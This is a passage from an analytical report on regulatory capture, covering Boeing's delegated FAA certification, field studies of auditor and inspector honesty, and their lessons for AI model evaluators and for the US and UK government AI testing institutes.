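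This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture than anything at Davis-Besse, because the decisions repeatedly favored Boeing and the company had pressed for at least one of them. But managers may legitimately overrule engineers, and the committee chose these cases because they looked bad. It did not count how often managers sided with their engineers against Boeing. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

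### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can reasonably ask who else would do the work. If each of Boeing's 1,500 unit members spent only a fifth of their time on FAA business, replacing them would take 300 full-time engineers, more than twelve times as many as the FAA's Boeing office had. The FAA would have to recruit many of them from the companies it oversees, and their knowledge of the newest designs would eventually fade.

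Flying also became much safer while delegation grew. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per passenger in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death.

This record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but not that delegation made it safer. Pilot training and equipment improved over the same period, and many aircraft in service were older than the 2005 programme. The figures also leave out the 346 people killed in 737 MAX crashes, because they were flying with foreign airlines. The House committee thinks the good record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

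The unions that represent FAA staff did not oppose all delegation, but in 2017 they objected to a plan to have engineers audit designs after approval instead of checking them beforehand. They warned that late audits would probably miss unsafe features.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of a unit like Boeing's. Supervisors may not interfere with members' work for the FAA, and the company may not stop members from contacting FAA staff directly. The law also limits the FAA's power to delegate certification of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react, a limit that would have applied to MCAS.

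| | Older individual system | Boeing's unit before the law | Boeing's unit since the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the engineer | The FAA | Boeing | Boeing, with FAA approval |
| Who pays | The manufacturer or other clients | Boeing | Boeing |
| Contact with the FAA | Regular, with a named official | Mostly through Boeing's managers and advisers | Direct, if the engineer wants it |
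| Protection from interference | The engineer answered to the FAA for the work | Company procedures and FAA enforcement | A legal ban, with fines |

Letting unit members contact the FAA directly is probably the most useful change, because it addresses what went wrong when members raised doubts about MCAS. But an engineer who accepts a colleague's reassurance still has no reason to call.

The ban on interference works best against open threats. It is much harder to prove that a manager gave an engineer a smaller pay rise for being strict. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit's management had reduced opportunities for interference, as The Air Current noted. The panel also found that the company could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings it uses to decide layoffs.

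### Inspectors in the factories

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. This was a production fault, not a design fault like MCAS, and it exposed weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw factories.

The FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month and sent more of its own inspectors into the factories. That February its administrator, Michael Whitaker, said about two dozen were at Boeing and half a dozen at Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages. He later told senators that the FAA had been too hands-off before the accident and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The new inspectors watched work on the factory floor and talked to the workers. Like resident inspectors at nuclear plants,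 they were government employees, so Boeing could not cut their pay, but they depended on its workers for candid answers.

The FAA had also taken back the final check of each aircraft before delivery, ending Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed the authority of Boeing's unit for three years. That September it returned part of the job, with the unit and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch production. In October it raised the limit on 737 MAX production to 42 a month, and it kept inspectors in the factories.

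Alternating weeks with Boeing's unit gives the FAA a simple way to check the unit's work. If FAA inspectors find many more faults in their weeks than the unit finds in its own, the unit may be too lenient. The comparison would be less reliable if Boeing could choose which week to present each aircraft.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the member thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. If the allegation is true, the legal ban had not stopped the kind of pressure that unit members reported in 2016.

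### When the firm controls the salary

A firm controls its own employees' pay, so it can make them lenient without offering them a future job. For example, a unit member 15 years from retirement who expects a harsh finding to cost them a promotion worth $15,000 a year would expect to lose $225,000. If they had a 5% chance of being caught staying silent, the penalty would have to reach $4.5 million to deter them. Cooling-off periods are irrelevant because unit members already work for the firm, and they can't rotate between firms without changing employers.

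Protecting an assessor's salary would help, but the firm also controls their workload, their other duties and which meetings they attend. Members of Boeing's unit complained about workload and schedules, and these pressures can lead to a hasty approval even if nobody wants a lenient one. An assessor therefore needs enough time to do the work, and somebody outside the firm needs to decide how much time that is.

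Safety staff at an AI developer would be in much the same position as Boeing's unit members if a government accepted their word that a model was safe. Embedded evaluators are better protected because they have an outside employer, although developers pay some of them and control the working conditions of all of them. Researchers cannot separate the effect of pay from the effects of supervision and workload in Boeing's history, so experiments on who pays the auditor are valuable.

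## What field studies show about inspectors' strictness

### An experiment with polluting plants

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. They worked for two years with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They changed how auditors got their work and pay, then measured how honest the auditors' reports were.

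Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor. At the plants in this study, auditors from private firms visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average. An audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, should have cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

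The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
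4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

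The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the rules changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations.

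Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

The study's main weakness is that it cannot show which of the four changes worked. It had too few plants to test each change separately, and some probably depend on the others. For example, back-checks alone may not do much if plants keep rehiring lenient auditors, and random assignment alone leaves plants free to bribe whichever auditor they get.

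There are hints about the separate effects of accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules when accuracy pay began, although auditors had also just seen how the pay formula scored their first-year readings. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules too, perhaps because they now expected checks there.

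The three-year limit evidently did not keep auditors honest under the old rules. If the plant chooses the replacement, the new auditor has as much reason to please the plant as the last one did.

### What a new inspector finds

Inspectors can become less strict even when the businesses they inspect don't pay them. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied Florida's restaurant inspectors, who work for the state. Jin and Lee compared the violations that an inspector reported on a second visit to a restaurant with those that a new inspector reported afterwards. After adjusting for each inspector's usual strictness, they found that the new inspectors reported 13–18% more violations.

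New inspectors find more violations than inspectors returning to a restaurant for a second visit, so repairs made after the first visit don't seem to be the whole reason violations fall. Jin and Lee think inspectors probably pay more attention the first time they visit a place. This is a more innocent explanation than friendship or hope of a job, and it implies that even an honest inspector with no ties to the owner will miss things, as early as the second visit.

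The study's weakness is that it counts all reported violations, whether or not the reports were correct. An inspector new to a kitchen might list trivial faults that one who knew it would sensibly ignore.

Inspectors can also find more violations without being replaced. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. Lee and Jin, in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, studied inspections from July 2003 to June 2009 and found that the device led to 11% more detected violations. That is nearly as large as the effect of a new inspector, and the state keeps the old inspector's knowledge of the restaurant. But a list of known violations will not help inspectors find new kinds.

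Private auditors seem to follow a similar pattern. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied auditors who check whether suppliers follow codes of conduct, using nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. In a video abstract of the paper, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) list the conditions under which audits found fewer violations:

- the audit team had visited the supplier before;
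- the auditors had less experience or training;
- everyone on the team was a man;
- the supplier paid for the audit, instead of the buyer.

These are associations, and other differences between suppliers could explain some of them. A factory may really have improved by the time the same team returns, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories than those that wait for a buyer to pay. The Gujarat experiment makes the payment result more believable because the researchers randomly assigned who would pay, although they also changed other things.

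Audit teams find more problems when they are new to a factory, but also when they have done many audits. An agency that rotates its inspectors can get both benefits by sending experienced inspectors to places they do not know. If it instead replaces the people who leave with beginners, it may lose as much as it gains.

### Examiners and their future employers

Studies of officials' real careers have found that the hope of a job can make them either more lenient or stricter.

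Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether to grant a patent and how much it should cover. Some later join law firms that handle patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers over 10,000 examiners and more than a million applications, according to Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*. About 1,000 of the examiners left for law firms.

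Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, as one would expect if they wanted to keep several possible employers. A patent's claims are the numbered statements of what it protects, and an examiner can make an applicant drop some of them. In an appendix, Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate that examiners eliminated 1.42 fewer claims for their future employers, though some estimates of this kind are sensitive to extreme values.

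Two findings count against the possibility that examiners approved more of a law firm's applications, and then wanted to work there, simply because the applications were excellent. Later patents cited the firm's patents less often than others, which suggests they were not especially good. The favouritism was also strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions, although hiring should not affect an examiner's opinion of a firm's work.

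This is the best evidence for material capture among these studies, but nobody assigned job prospects at random, and citations are only a rough measure of a patent's quality.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) reached a more favourable conclusion about American bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They collected the career histories of more than 35,000 current and former regulators from CVs posted on a professional networking site, according to Cochrane (2014). They compared the regulators' job moves with enforcement actions in different states.

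More people left bank regulation when enforcement was intense, and even more joined it. If banks mainly hired officials to reward leniency, more officials should have left when enforcement was lax. Lucca and colleagues think the pattern they found fits the schooling argument.

However, the study measured enforcement by state, not by individual examiner. Banks facing tough enforcement may well need more people who know the rules, but they could still hire the most lenient of the officials available. The result is evidence against a simple exchange of leniency for jobs, but it cannot show that strict examiners had better careers than lenient ones. People who post their CVs online may also be more interested in changing jobs than their colleagues.

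*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. On the whole, the results also fit the schooling argument. An early version of the paper found that lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC were more likely to have referred cases to the Justice Department or named chief executives as defendants, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). But the researchers also found some evidence of lawyers being lenient to please future employers.

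The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases that reached court. An SEC lawyer who wants to do a favour can do so earlier, by not pursuing an investigation. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, said in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. In a published discussion of the paper, Hayes (2015) also examined how it measured job incentives and the strictness of enforcement, which are both hard to observe directly.

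Cox and Thomas wrote in *Revolving Elites* (2019) that research was inconclusive on whether the revolving door had weakened the SEC's enforcement. A study summarised in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) noted that researchers' conclusions about the revolving door can change with the agency they examine. This seems a better reading than treating either the patent examiners or the SEC lawyers as typical.

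One likely reason for the difference is that the future employers want different things. A patent law firm's clients benefit when an examiner is lenient. Firms that defend companies against the SEC get more work when the SEC is aggressive, so they have less reason to resent a strict official. An evaluator who hopes to work for the AI developer they are assessing is probably closer to the patent examiner, because a harsh finding could delay the developer's product. The developer's safety team might still want to hire someone good at finding faults, but the managers responsible for the release might not.

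### Inspectors' attitudes and their decisions

The studies so far mostly looked at what inspectors did. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) also examined what inspectors of Australian nursing homes thought about the industry, and whether those attitudes predicted how tough the inspectors were in practice.

A study of nursing home inspectors found three attitudes that people might call capture. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with nursing homes' difficulties in meeting the standards, and some did not believe in tough enforcement. An inspector could have one of these attitudes without the others. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Those who wanted a job in the industry were more likely to identify or sympathise with it.

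But neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how strictly they enforced the rules. An inspector may like a nursing home's manager and still give the home a bad rating. This finding fits poorly with Kwak's theory of cultural capture, which assumes that such attitudes affect decisions.

Sympathy could still be harmful despite this result, because questions measure attitudes imperfectly, which makes any real connection look weaker. Attitudes may also matter less where inspectors judge homes against written standards, which evaluators of AI models mostly lack.

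Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. An agency can therefore become more lenient because its strict inspectors leave, even if none of its inspectors change their minds. Some may leave because companies want to hire them, as the schooling argument predicts, and others because they are tired of fighting with their managers. A longer cooling-off period might discourage the first group from leaving, but it would not affect the second.

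They concluded that capture depends more on an inspector's situation than on where the inspector has worked, so they considered restrictions on hiring from the industry, or on leaving for it, a flawed policy. That may go too far, because the patent study found that future employers did affect decisions. But their conclusion is a good argument against excluding every evaluator who once worked for an AI developer, especially when so few other people have the necessary expertise.

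### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The following ranking goes by how convincing the evidence is, not by how much each safeguard might achieve.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Random assignment, pay from a central pool, back-checks and pay for accuracy, used together | A randomised experiment that checked reports against separate measurements (Duflo and colleagues) | The separate effect of each part |
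| 2 | Rotation | More violations reported by new inspectors (Jin and Lee) | Whether the extra violations matter, and what the old inspector's knowledge was worth |
| 3 | Training and checklists | More violations detected with a handheld device (Lee and Jin) | Whether they help with unfamiliar faults |
| 4 | Cooling-off periods | Leniency towards future employers (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | Officials in other agencies became stricter, and none of these studies tested a ban |
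| 5 | Selecting inspectors by their attitudes or past jobs | A link between careers and attitudes (Makkai and Braithwaite) | The weak link to actual enforcement |

If an agency could afford only one part of the Gujarat package, back-checks would be a sensible choice. They give inspectors a reason to be accurate and show the agency how accurate its inspectors are. Without them, the researchers in Gujarat would not have known that the ordinary reports were false. An agency that introduces rotation or training can also use back-checks to find out whether the change helped.

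The package also seems affordable where inspections are cheap. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that it cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, but they warned that these figures rested on strong assumptions. They also measured only two years, and the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

Cooling-off periods rank low because the evidence is mixed and because they may hinder recruitment, a problem the other safeguards mostly avoid. Of the American bank regulators who started in 1988, 88% were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. The most educated tended to leave soonest. Lucca and colleagues warn that limits on movement could make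 such people even harder to recruit.

### Applying the results to AI developers

The auditors in Gujarat resemble embedded evaluators in that they worked for private firms, and the companies they checked normally chose and paid them. A central pool that assigned evaluators to AI developers would remove much of the incentive to please a particular developer. But Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down, and the plants that cleaned up were mainly those at risk of severe penalties. Private evaluators at an AI developer have no such regulator to report to, so better incentives might make their reports more accurate without making the developer more careful.

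Random assignment would also be harder to test with AI developers, because the experiment in Gujarat needed hundreds of plants and there are only a few leading developers. Researchers could instead randomise smaller things, such as which evaluator examines which version of a model, or which results a second team repeats.

The results on familiarity also need some adjustment for AI developers. A new restaurant inspector can see the whole kitchen in one visit, but an evaluator needs longer to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues similarly say that financial auditors may need assignments of more than a year because learning a client's books takes time.

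Back-checks suit the parts of an evaluation that someone can repeat. Suppose an evaluator reads 500 records of a model's behaviour and marks those in which the model did something forbidden. A second team could read a random 100 of the 500 without seeing the evaluator's marks. If the evaluator had marked 5 of those 100 and the second team marked 15, somebody should find out why. Many such checks would show whether the evaluator consistently missed cases, and whether they missed more the longer they stayed at the developer.

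Other parts of the evaluator's job are much harder to check. A second team can recount forbidden actions, but it cannot measure whether the developer's safeguards are good enough to release the model. Two careful evaluators might disagree about that even if neither has any tie to the company. The absence of an accident would not prove the more lenient one right, because serious accidents may be rare even when the safeguards are poor. The field studies therefore give good guidance on how to keep evaluators honest about what they observe, but much less on how to tell whether their final judgements are sound.

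## Government AI testers in the United States and Britain

The government bodies that test AI models in the United States and Britain have no power like that of Gujarat's pollution regulator, which could cut off a plant's electricity after an honest audit. Their staff are public officials, unlike the staff of METR and the other private evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they too see only what the developers agree to show them.

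The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the American body, which the department set up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (NIST, 2024). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by October 2026 had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak created as prime minister in 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

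### Testing without legal powers

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to demand a model or stop its release | None | None |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Six small teams, none of them hiring in September 2026 |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
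| Publication | Research and some test results, not always naming the model | Very little since June 2026, on instructions from the administration |

CAISI looks mainly for abilities that threaten national security, such as helping someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Specialists from other agencies may join in, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

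That day's agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with the British institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

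The British government signed memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. They cover both cooperation with the AI Security Institute and plans to use the companies' products in public services. A government that tests a company's models while hoping to attract its investment has a reason to test them leniently, even if nobody at the company asks it to.

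CAISSI's legal position is weak. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a research unit that reports to NIST's director. Tom's Hardware noted that it lacks permanent legal standing and that bills to grant that standing had not passed. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the power to penalise plants, but CAISSI depends on the Commerce secretary even for its name and tasks.

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISSI, does have power over AI developers. In June 2026 the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The department did this through export controls. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that Chris Fall, then CAISSI's director, was behind the talks with Anthropic about restoring access. CAISSI's staff could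 therefore influence such a decision, but the commerce secretary made this one.

### What a tester risks by displeasing a developer

A developer that resents a critical report could make testing harder without cancelling its agreement. It could deliver its next model a week before release instead of a month, or withhold the version without safeguards. Its engineers could take longer to explain an odd result. Each would have an innocent explanation, because developers are often in a hurry and change their plans late. The testers would still know less about the next model, and so would the ministers or officials who rely on them for early warning.

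A government pays for its own testing institute whatever the developers think of it, whereas a private evaluator that loses a contract may lose income as well as access. But CAISSI also needs political support, and some of that has come from the companies it tests. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, said that in June 2026 OpenAI called for CAISSI to have more resources and responsibilities, and talked to administration officials about preserving its power. A tester with a small budget and little political support may hesitate to offend a company that is defending it.

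OpenAI's support isn't evidence that CAISI is lenient. A developer might want a respected tester so that the public trusts its models. It might also prefer a civilian office it knows to security agencies it doesn't, and the administration was moving towards those agencies. There were likewise several possible reasons why large firms stopped opposing the cotton dust rule.

Developers also have reasons to keep cooperating. All five large American developers had agreements by May 2026, so one that withdrew would attract attention. It might also fear how the government would respond, given the block on Anthropic's models the following month.

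Testing was still voluntary after that summer's changes. A June executive order directed agencies to ask developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). The White House finished a voluntary framework for these tests in August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Many details of the new process were confidential, Tucker (2026) noted in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer faces any consequences for doing badly in a test.

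### Findings that developers would not have liked

Both institutes have published unwelcome results. In May 2024, the British institute reported that five models, which it did not name, were all highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). In a joint report that November, the two institutes named the model they had tested, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and said testers had got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. In December 2025, the British institute wrote that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

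A captured tester would probably not have published these results, but they did little harm to any one company. If every model fails, no developer looks worse than its competitors, and customers can't tell which of five anonymous models to avoid. A report that ranked named developers, or one that a developer had tried to delay, would be better evidence of independence. Such reports are risky for the institutes because, under their agreements, the lowest-ranked developer could decline to take part in the next one.

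CAISSI has been freer to criticise Chinese developers. NDTV mentions its published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and CAISSI needs no agreement with the companies and has no access to lose. Comparing its reports on Chinese and American models might show whether it goes easier on the developers whose cooperation it needs. But a difference could also reflect national rivalry, since CAISSI's official tasks include assessing the models of "adversaries" of the United States.

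In early June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. They had also told it to remove its announcement of the May agreements, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so CAISSI must have finished and published its assessment of that model after the reported instruction. The ban apparently had an exception or was interrupted, and the report that appeared was about a foreign competitor. Meanwhile, American developers avoided any public criticism CAISSI might have made of their models.

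### No government inspectors on site

There is no well-documented case of a government stationing an inspector inside an AI developer or seconding one to a developer. NIST's notice of the May agreements covers access to models, joint research and the exchange of information, but does not mention officials working in the companies' offices. The notice is only a summary, so a small or confidential arrangement is possible. CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco, which makes it easier to meet with OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in the city, but does not put its staff on site.

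Government testers therefore learn different things than resident inspectors do. A tester who has a model without safeguards can discover that it writes dangerous software, but will not overhear an engineer complaining that managers cut a safety review short, or notice that nobody reads a monitoring system's alerts. The developer also chooses when to hand over the model and may change it before release. However, a tester who works in a government office is less likely to befriend the developer's staff or come to share their priorities.

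Examples of developers lending staff to government testers are also hard to find. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, lists several ways for experts to work with CAISI, including as guest researchers. It does not specify whether a developer's employees could apply, who would pay them, or which tests they would have to avoid.

In the nearest documented case, the US Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, a part-time reserve officer in June 2025, along with executives from other technology companies. He kept his job at OpenAI. The Army wanted advice on adopting new technology, so Weil was not overseeing his employer, but the arrangement shows that a government will accept help from people a developer still pays.

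A similar arrangement inside a testing institute would be riskier, because a secondee from a developer already has a job there to return to, while an ordinary official can only hope for one. Secondees would, however, know a great deal about how such models work and where their safeguards usually fail. An institute could use that knowledge with less risk by keeping secondees away from tests of models made by their employer or its closest competitors, but there are so few leading developers that this might leave them with little to do.

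### The White House and CAISSI

CAISSI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and forced him out after four days. Fall replaced him and resigned three months later, in July, without a public explanation. Since then Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has also been CAISSI's acting director. Also in July, the White House left CAISSI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department took part.

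The White House was meanwhile taking a larger role in CAISSI. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross to help manage it. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

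On 8 November, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who requested anonymity to protect current staff. CAISSI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking about the missing reports since August. CAISSI's budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

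Some critics worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings in deference to the technology industry. The Associated Press did not report that this had happened to any particular finding. But an informal arrangement makes such changes harder to detect, because there may be no written record of who asked for them. The OCC's bank examiners must now keep a record of dropped findings, but CAISSI is not publicly known to keep one.

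Others think that working closer to the president could bring CAISSI prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. Its findings might also have more effect, because a tester's warning achieves little unless a superior is willing to act on it, as at Davis-Besse. This argument would be more convincing if CAISSI could still publish, because the public will not learn whether the White House acted on a worrying result it received in private.

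### Political control or industry capture

The evidence for political control of CAISSI is strong. White House officials chose to remove its director, halt its reports and bring its senior staff closer to the White House. The evidence that AI developers captured it is much weaker, partly because in the best-documented lobbying, OpenAI was trying to preserve the centre's role when the administration reduced it. Nobody has shown that a developer asked for the reports to stop, so the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test.

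The companies may still have benefited. An American developer whose model did badly in a CAISSI test no longer has to fear that customers will read about it. But the officials who wanted the change were mostly arguing for more attention to security, which could lead to stricter tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more in evaluations. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned instead that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. Sacks came from the technology investment business, so his advice is better evidence of the industry's outlook inside the White House than anything Cairncross did, though sincere belief would also explain it.

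NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include evaluating dangerous capabilities and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. The centre is also meant to be the industry's main contact in government. An official with these instructions might favour an American developer without being captured by it, because helping American developers is part of the job.

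In June 2026 Trump was also considering whether the government should acquire stakes in AI companies, according to Reuters. If it did, a harsh finding by CAISI could reduce the value of the government's own shares, which would create a conflict of interest even if the developer did not try to influence anyone. A private assessor who owned shares in a developer would have the same conflict.

Staff rotation and cooling-off periods do not protect a report from White House interference. A fixed term would make a director harder to remove, and a legal duty to publish would make results harder to suppress. Either would require an act of Congress, and a president could still appoint a director who preferred mild reports.

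### Officials who joined AI developers

Staff moves between governments and AI developers are easier to document than influence over test results. Several of the best-known moves involve people who helped create the institutes.

| Person | Public role | Role at the developer | Restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister, 2022–2024 | Adviser to Anthropic, and to Microsoft | Two-year ban on lobbying the government |
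| Liam Booth-Smith | Sunak's chief of staff | Head of external affairs at Anthropic | Two-year ban on lobbying the government |
| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA, a public research funder, and former AI adviser to the prime minister | Global lobbying role at Anthropic, while keeping the ARIA post | Under question in Parliament in September 2026 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute | Joined Anthropic in 2025 | Federal limits on lobbying by former officials |

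Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, which Anthropic's leaders attended. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (Acoba), which vetted former ministers' jobs, warned that his role could offer "unfair access and influence" (Bicer, 2026, Anadolu Agency). Acoba barred him from lobbying the government on Anthropic's behalf. Sunak said his work would be internally focused and he would give his earnings from both companies to charity. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* reports that the lobbying bans on him and Booth-Smith last two years. It argues that the bans are probably not enough, because companies also hire such people for their understanding of how government works.

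This doubt is reasonable, because a lobbying ban stops a former official from calling old colleagues on the company's behalf but not from telling the company which arguments will persuade them. The ban also doesn't reduce the financial reward for joining the developer, unless the developer pays less for someone who cannot lobby. American bank examiners face a stricter rule for a shorter time. For a year after leaving their posts, they may not take a job at a bank they examined.

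Clifford's case is different because he has not left public office. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, called his two roles "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment had taken place before the government let him stay at ARIA, and how it would protect commercially valuable information. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him step aside from particular decisions, and requested a reply by 18 September.

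ARIA funds research, much of it related to AI, and does not inspect Anthropic. The danger is therefore that Clifford could favour Anthropic in funding decisions or pass on what ARIA knows about its competitors, not that he could soften a safety report. Stepping aside from decisions about Anthropic can address the first risk, but it does less to address the second because he would still know what he had read.

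Kelly's move is more like a bank examiner joining the bank she examined, because her institute signed an agreement with Anthropic and tested its model while she was director. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year but lets them join a company immediately. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, also went to Anthropic, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board. Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, written for the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, that such hiring helps the industry obtain lax regulation and lucrative contracts.

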